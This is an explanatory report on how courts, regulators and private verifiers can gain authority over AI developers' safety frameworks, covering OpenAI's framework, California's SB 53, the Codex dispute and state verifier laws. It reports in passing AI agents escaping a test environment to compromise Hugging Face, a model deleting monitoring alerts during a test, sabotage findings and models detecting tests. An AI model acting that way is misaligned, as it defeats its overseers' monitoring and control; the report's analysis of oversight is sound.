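# How outside bodies gain, keep and lose binding authority over AI developers' safety rules

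## What binding authority over a developer's safety rules means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a document stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

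A developer that writes its own safety rules also decides what they mean, unless someone else has the final say. An outside body is any organisation that judges the developer's conduct and is not under its control, such as an agency, a court, a standards body, an auditor or an industry regulator. It has interpretive authority if it decides what a rule means when the parties disagree, and its reading is binding if the developer must follow it or face a legal, contractual or market consequence. So far, outside bodies have little such authority over frontier AI developers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues judged in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) that outsiders at most laboratories could ask, warn or publish, but could not stop anything.

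### Why a framework needs interpreting

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure published promises against a demanding benchmark, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The frameworks' wording matters more here. Companies attach phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to decisions as large as pausing development, and they define tolerable risk with words like "severe" without stating what would make a risk severe. As a result, an outsider reading the document often can't tell whether the company has kept its word.

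An invented clause might read, "if a model reaches high cyber capability, we will apply added safeguards before release". It looks like a plain promise, but people would argue over it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a fairly similar promise at greater length, so it is a decent guide to those arguments.

Test scores alone don't determine whether a model "reaches" high cyber capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's then-latest model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a successor scored 76% in November. OpenAI defines "High" by whether a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and somebody has to decide how hard is reasonable. Under the framework, test scores inform the decision, which also reflects "holistic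 judgment". OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better software around a model can draw more out of it. The same model could therefore fall short in March and "reach" the level in June without being retrained.

When a duty takes effect also depends on how certain one must be that a model has reached the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the next level, Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra "meets" it. If the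 invented clause governed a model with that history, the duty to add safeguards would begin in early August on a cautious reading and in September on a literal one. OpenAI locked Astra down at the earlier point, but it chose for itself which reading to follow.

"Added safeguards" is even looser. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and checking customers' identities, but says the list is not a "definitive checklist". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The invented clause lacks even that standard, so a developer could comply by adding one weak filter. OpenAI has also reserved the option of adjusting its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It may do this only if it judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces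 the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Someone would have to interpret the condition about overall risk as well.

The remaining term in the invented clause is "release", and it is unclear whether that covers a model that only the company's own staff use. For High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before external deployment, and protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further and separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The invented clause uses one word for all these stages. In July 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating left their test environment and compromised parts of the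 systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had released them in the ordinary sense. That November, OpenAI gave a Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* described this as a release, but a developer's lawyer might argue that it was a "restricted trial" and so fell outside the invented clause.

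With no outside body, the company interprets its own promise and settles every one of these disputes itself. At OpenAI, the company's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Most developers describe less structure than this. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for board-level risk oversight.

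### Writing, interpreting and enforcing

Authority over a safety rule includes the powers to write it, interpret it and enforce it. A developer with a voluntary framework holds all three, so it can win any argument about the text by changing it. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it declared that Astra met that threshold. OpenAI may have had excellent reasons for the rewrite, and the 2025 version had said that the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But an outsider whose objection relied on the old wording would have had no way to hold the company to it.

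Elsewhere, different bodies hold the powers to write, interpret and enforce rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together authorities from 28 jurisdictions, writes common standards for banks and leaves national regulators to apply them. An arbitrator interprets a contract that other people wrote, and if the loser won't pay, the winner has to go to court to collect. A bailiff who then seizes the loser's property enforces the decision but has no say in what the contract meant. Similarly, an attorney general can bring and argue a case, but a court decides what the law required. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a "loss of control" across some 80 incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

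An outside body can also have inside access to a developer without holding any of these powers. The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Their access extends to unreleased models and training data. Yet in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. Even if they could see every message, they could only examine and report, not overrule OpenAI's reading of "release".

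*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which shows clearly where the gap is. Somebody must be able to see what the company did, somebody must be able to make it justify itself, and somebody must be able to impose consequences. The assessors do much of the seeing. Rost's example of a body that can impose consequences is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can order recalls of medical devices, require changes to their labels and withdraw permission to sell them.

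### Four questions for any outside body

Whether a body's interpretation of a developer's safety rules is binding depends on four questions, which apply equally to a court, a private auditor or a committee the developer set up itself.

1. Whose reading prevails when the developer and the body disagree?
2. What follows if the developer disobeys?
3. Who can override the body's reading?
4. How can the body lose its role?

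Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI does not give Apollo binding authority. If the two disagree about whether safeguards suffice, OpenAI's view prevails. Apollo can then publish an unfavourable report, which could harm OpenAI, depending on how readers respond. OpenAI doesn't need to override Apollo's judgment, but it can affect the report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms: OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The engagement lasts four months, so OpenAI can end Apollo's role by not renewing it.

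The answers are very different for a bank supervisor. It too may have staff inside the institution, but the state or an industry levy funds them, and its powers range from sending a warning letter to withdrawing the bank's licence. Its reading of the rules prevails unless someone with legal power over it intervenes, and the bank can't dismiss it. But having these powers is not quite enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. So the question about disobedience has to cover both what the body may do and what people expect it to do.

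### Four routes to authority

The most direct route is a statute that requires something of developers and names who enforces it. The statute need not contain the safety rule itself. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. This gives a sentence like the invented clause legal force without making it clearer. Stelling and colleagues remark that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear", so a statute can establish who may punish a breach without establishing who decides what a breach is.

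Delegation means that whoever holds a power, usually a legislature or an agency, hands it to another body. One example is independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems or developers against stated criteria. A company can also delegate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract under which an outside supervisor could halt certain actions, such as a training run above a stated size. A pooled fund would pay for the supervision so that no laboratory pays its own examiner. A delegated power depends on the terms of the grant, and the giver may be able to take it back.

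A body can also build authority one decision at a time by setting precedents, which are decisions that later decision-makers follow out of duty or habit. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but barred them from letting it determine a sentence and required written warnings about its limits. Lower courts in Wisconsin must follow that ruling. If a court with similar standing held that "release" in the invented clause includes use by a developer's own staff, the next developer with the same wording would know before anyone sued that its clause covered such use. But a court can't set a precedent until someone brings it a case.

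Practice is the loosest route to binding authority. People follow a body's interpretations because others do and because refusing looks bad, and over time those interpretations gain a weight that no document gave them. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. This supervision later became statutory. A practice can start quickly because it needs no law, but it is also easy to cut back. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the terms that appeared in November were much narrower. OpenAI said in a statement to the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that it expects to deepen such arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. Nothing in the practice so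 far obliges it to do so.

### Deference, override and entrenchment

However a body came by its authority, three further ideas help to describe how much that authority is worth.

Deference means that a court accepts another body's reading of a rule even though the court might have read it differently. If an agency decides that "release" covers internal use and a developer sues, a deferential judge asks whether the agency's reading is reasonable, while a judge who owes no deference decides what the word means and may disagree with the agency. For forty years US federal courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The ruling reduced the weight of agencies' readings although no legislature had changed the agencies' powers.

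An override occurs when someone with greater power cancels a body's reading of a rule. A legislature can amend the statute, and a higher court can reverse the ruling. If the framework is voluntary, the developer can override the reading alone, by editing "release" to "public release". Stelling and colleagues found edits of this kind at the AI company xAI, which described what it "would" do in February 2025 but what it "may" do in August, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. They add that such changes sometimes reflect learning, but that outsiders can't tell whether they do without a published explanation.

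A body's authority is entrenched when it is hard to remove or ignore. A statute doesn't guarantee this, since a legislature can easily repeal a law that nobody relies on. A private body could be more entrenched than a statutory one if, for example, insurers and large customers had written its interpretations of the safety rules into their contracts, so that a developer who ignored the body would lose insurance and sales.

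### Should outsiders have the last word?

The case for outside authority starts from the developer's conflicting interests, because a developer judging its own conduct also competes with other developers and loses from any delay. A company can interpret its own framework without much harm if the framework is only a tool for its own learning, but a promise to the public is worth little if the company decides afterwards what it meant. If an outside body published its interpretation in advance, rival developers would also know that the same words bind all of them.

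But the people who understand a frontier model best mostly work for its developer. Rost argues that outside review weakens as the gap between the system and its overseers grows, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and full access to a model's internals does not fix this. Outside bodies may also be too slow to recognise problems. In May, OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face incident, but they did not grasp its wider significance until July, and an outside body would probably not have been quicker. Reading the rules rigidly could also keep safeguards in place after they have stopped making sense.

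Capture is the danger that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because a body that relies on developers for its information, its income and its staff's next jobs has reason to please them. An outside body with real power must also be accountable. If it blocks a safe model or clears an unsafe one, the public needs to be able to find out why and to correct or replace the body, and an unelected private organisation may not provide a way to do either.

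These objections apply more strongly to some parts of the invented clause than to others. The developer has a large advantage in deciding whether a model has "reached" high cyber capability, because that question takes scarce expertise and may need a quick answer. Whether "release" includes internal use is a question that an outside body could settle once, before the model exists, without that expertise or time pressure.

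## California's SB 53 and the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required

Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from a large developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, leaves the developer to write the framework and makes the state's Attorney General responsible for suing over breaches. The first dispute over a framework's meaning arose within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

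### What a developer must publish and follow

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Section 22757.12(a) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The words "comply with" make following the framework a legal duty, where it had previously been a voluntary promise.

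Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

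The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer decides what to say about each matter. Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball of the policy group ARI complain in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of SB 53. A developer complies with section 22757.12(a) if its framework covers the ten matters and it follows that framework, even if the framework is weak.

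Legislators had considered a stricter version of SB 53 that, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. A later California Legislature analysis records that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and that assessments of models in internal use became confidential.

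When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. So a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish this report. It must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The definition of "deploy" covers only the statute's own terms, so it wouldn't settle what "release" means in a company's framework, as in the invented clause about high cyber capability.

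Section 22757.12(e) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Section 22757.15 separately penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and has no good-faith exception. A company that honestly misread its framework could therefore avoid liability for misleading the public and still owe a penalty for breaching the framework.

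The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the duty. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer leaves out one safeguard for three months, a court might count a single violation or one for each day, which would be about ninety.

### Who can act on a breach

The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, receives and reviews reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of the reports without naming the companies.

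The office can't write rules about what a framework must contain or issue a ruling on what a clause in a developer's framework means. SB 53 lets it make regulations only to designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as California's, which a developer can then follow instead.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and he can't impose it himself, so a court would make the final decision on what a framework required. An advocacy group that spots a breach can publish its findings or write to the Attorney General, but it can't sue the developer under this provision. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to him, and SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against them.

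### The Midas Project's reading and OpenAI's

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on February 5, 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests and completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

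OpenAI responded with safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, monitoring and identity checks for heavy users of the riskier functions. These offer less protection against a misaligned model, for which the framework has separate safeguards.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes a clause in OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. The safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the clause applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods.

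| Point in dispute | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High cyber rating | A High cyber rating together with long-range autonomy |
| What follows if the wording is unclear | OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model | The wording is ambiguous, and the system card clarifies what OpenAI meant |
| Whether the model has long-range autonomy | OpenAI can't prove that it lacks it, since an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work | Proxy tests did not show it, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed |
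| Whether OpenAI complied | It broke its framework, and so SB 53 | It is confident that it complied with SB 53 |

OpenAI's position on the wording is awkward because the autonomy condition that excuses it appears in a document it published alongside the model, and a reader who had only the framework would have had to guess at that condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI may well have had the condition in mind from the start, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own.

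If OpenAI is right about the wording, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI's testers wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts that were blocking it. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version, found it better at sabotage than earlier models and human practitioners. On the other hand, the model solved none of a group of multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception, and its sabotage tests were short tasks in which Apollo had told the model to do harm. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

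OpenAI also applied a more cautious standard to cybersecurity than to long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that rating out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because proxy tests hadn't demonstrated it. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. A company could reasonably reply that its thresholds would mean nothing if it had to presume every capability it has no good test for. But the framework would then need to state which standard of proof applies to each capability, and someone outside the company would need to be able to hold the company to those standards.

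### Who could settle the dispute

As of mid-November 2026, no official is known to have ruled on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's reading has prevailed by default, because the model went on sale and nobody with the power to contest that reading has publicly done so.

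A similar argument followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the models involved had met OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, the level above High. Calvin said the framework requires OpenAI to put specified safeguards in place at that level before it continues development. He asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and what it planned to do, but he had no power to compel an answer.

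Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described as the first state lawsuit over the agents' attacks. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

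Those older laws have advantages for him. Under SB 53 he can ask for a civil penalty, but in this suit he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's incident rules may also be a poor fit for the attack. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue for years about whether agents that escaped from a cyber evaluation meet those conditions.

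The framework could still come before the judge indirectly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was secure while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the safety framework, the judge may have to decide what the framework required before deciding whether the assurances were misleading. OpenAI disputes Bonta's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

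An enforcer needs to know what a developer did before he can contest its interpretation. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his office's claim that it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. The autonomy question in the Codex dispute would depend on evidence from OpenAI, which holds the relevant test results and expert judgments.

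Bonta's office is trying to become better at evaluating such evidence. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report based on a Reuters interview, describes a new programme in the office for AI oversight, accountability and regulation. The office also has some influence over OpenAI that it doesn't have over other developers. It investigated the company's corporate restructuring for a year and a half, and in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that he had secured concessions ensuring that safety "will be prioritized". That promise is vaguer than the framework and would raise the same problem of interpretation.

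### What a first ruling would fix

If Bonta sued OpenAI under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a trial court's judgment would bind OpenAI and the state, but other California judges could disagree with it. If the loser appealed, a published Court of Appeal opinion would bind trial courts across the state. A settlement would bind only its parties and might leave the meaning of the clause undecided, though other developers' lawyers would study its terms.

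The most important question for a court would be whose understanding of a framework counts. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, but it doesn't specify how to construe a document that a company wrote. A judge could consider what OpenAI meant by the clause, since the company's engineers chose the words, many of the terms are technical, and it may seem unfair to penalise a company for a promise it never intended to make. Or the judge could consider what an informed outsider would have understood, since the legislature passed SB 53 so that the public could see what developers were committing to, and an unpublished intention doesn't help the public do that.

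The second approach serves the law's purpose better, but holding developers to the plain meaning of their frameworks could give them a reason to write vaguer ones, with phrases like "may consider" that are hard to breach. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such language in frameworks that companies published before SB 53 took effect, and a $1 million penalty for breaking clear promises, with none for weak ones, would encourage more of it. A court could limit this by finding that a sufficiently empty document doesn't "describe" an approach to the ten required matters, but no court has yet considered how much detail a framework needs.

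A ruling could also settle when a clarification counts as an amendment. Under section 22757.12(b), a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer would have little need to follow this procedure if it could add conditions by presenting them as explanations. If the autonomy condition was already in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI did not have to publish a new version or a justification. If OpenAI added the condition in February, it changed its framework through a system card, and the model's release would have to be judged against the old wording.

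### The developer can still rewrite the rule

Even if OpenAI lost in court, it could change the clause the next day. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but they don't need anyone's approval to change them. A developer must explain a change, but the law sets no standard for the explanation. Johnston, who accuses OpenAI of breaking the law, has likewise described it as requiring developers to pick a safety plan, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

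Anthropic made a large change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones without making the world safer. But a company is most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the pledge no longer applies when the public would most want it to.

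Haykel and Kimball write that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. They want government to set mandatory standards, with developers contributing expertise but not writing the rules that bind them. SB 53 would not have supplied an outside standard. A company that made Anthropic's change to the framework it publishes under SB 53 would have to post the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and the Attorney General could then enforce only the weaker promise.

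The Attorney General could still sue over what the company did under the old version. A developer can't excuse a past breach by editing the document afterwards, provided that a court can establish what the old words meant and when the new ones took effect. This makes it riskier to ignore a commitment while it is in force. The publication duty also makes it more embarrassing to abandon one, because critics have a dated text and an official justification to attack.

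California's legislature can amend or repeal the act, and the act itself yields to federal law that pre-empts it. According to his office, Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. If Congress succeeded, he could lose his authority over frameworks before any court had interpreted one.

### New York's office and California's next choices

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves, but it is administered by a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That office may make rules, while California's Office of Emergency Services may do so only to recognise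 federal reporting standards. Depending on how far its rulemaking power reaches, New York could tell all covered developers in advance how to handle a question like the one about autonomy, instead of waiting until one of them releases a model and an attorney general sues.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California can work with what SB 53 provides. The paper starts from the dilemma that governments may lock in bad policy if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

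Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices to shape how it manages these risks for years. These choices include which companies the rules should cover, how officials should sort through incident reports, and how detailed frameworks should be. The last choice bears on the Codex dispute, because a more detailed clause would have stated whether autonomy mattered. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also think SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI in the United States.

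Checking is currently the weaker half of the scheme. SB 53 entitles the Office of Emergency Services to receive summaries and incident reports, but not to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary. Few people could do that work, and they move between the state and the companies it oversees. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

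## State-approved private verifiers in California, Connecticut and Illinois

A state with too few experts to check developers' claims can approve independent verification organizations (IVOs) to do the checking. Connecticut created a pilot scheme for IVOs in May 2026, and California passed an IVO law that September. Between those dates, Illinois chose instead to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The authority of these private bodies depends on whether developers must hire them and what legal effect their findings have.

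### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, which she called "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises her proposal as requiring AI developers to pay for oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold accountable. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance" and likened it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned that into model legislation.

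In such a scheme, the government would choose an outcome, for example that a new model must not make it much easier to attack hospitals' computers. Competing verifiers would each work out which tests and safeguards achieve that outcome, and the government would license the credible verifiers. A developer would pick a licensed verifier and satisfy its requirements. If a verifier approved models that went on to cause harm, the government could revoke its licence.

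Verifiers would have a good deal of interpretive authority, because the legislature would deliberately leave "much easier" vague and each verifier would decide what it meant. But a developer that disliked one verifier's interpretation could switch to another verifier, so an interpretation would bind only the clients who stayed.

Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers would be closer to the work and that competition would push them to improve. But the government must still be able to tell a good verifier from a lenient one, which takes some of the expertise supporters say it lacks. This may take less expertise than writing good technical rules, because a bad safety record is easier to recognise. For rare catastrophes, though, there may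 be no such record until one has happened.

### How SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Legislators replaced the whole text in March, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covers its later history. Under the March version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each would have submitted a plan for keeping risks acceptable, certified the models that met its requirements and decertified those that didn't. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this defense "civil immunity".

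By May 2025, legislators had reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, as the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records. Suppose an attacker used a certified model to shut down a hospital and a patient sued the developer. Certification would have defeated the claim under the March version, but under the May version the patient could still have won by proving that the developer had been careless, for instance by ignoring warnings about such attacks.

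Both 2025 versions gave private verifiers more authority than the law California eventually enacted. The certifying body would have written the criteria, decided whether a model met them and issued a certificate that could change the result of a lawsuit. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer that refused it would not have had the certificate's protection if injured people sued.

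In January 2026, legislators dropped the liability protection from the bill and gave the Attorney General's role to a new state commission. The private bodies, now called IVOs, would still have set standards for particular industries, such as health care and energy. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, an IVO could have revoked a developer's certificate at any time, and the commission could have revoked its approval of an IVO at any time. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

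A June version gave the job of writing standards to the commission instead of the IVOs. The commission's seven members would have come from AI companies, academia, civil society, labour, accountancy and the Attorney General's office. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to show they did substantially better. IVOs would have applied the advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards were advice or, in effect, regulation. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that states could create separate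 schemes with conflicting ideas of best practice.

Later that summer, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standard. The Senate accepted the final text 37–0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. SB 813 is now law as Chapter 179 of California's statutes of 2026. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, but only the liability shield described in its essay did.

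### What California enacted

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, responsible for designating IVOs. By January 1, 2028, the agency must set out how to apply, what criteria an IVO must meet and how the agency will suspend or terminate a designation. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO, so the agency could meet its deadline without approving any.

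An applicant must show that it is competent and disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. When deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider factors such as misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

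All these criteria concern the verifier. The agency doesn't decide how safe a model has to be. It must convene working groups, whose members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, but a developer isn't liable merely for failing to meet one of them. A developer also doesn't have to hire an IVO to build, release or operate a model in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office accurately calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

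An audit's only express legal effect is in lawsuits claiming that an AI system caused harm, where the fact that someone performed the audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit as a sign of care, the injured person can argue that it was shallow or that the developer ignored it, and the court decides. The clause may not help the Attorney General much in suing a developer for breaking its safety framework, because a claim under SB 53 need not allege harm. He would have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence to use an audit there.

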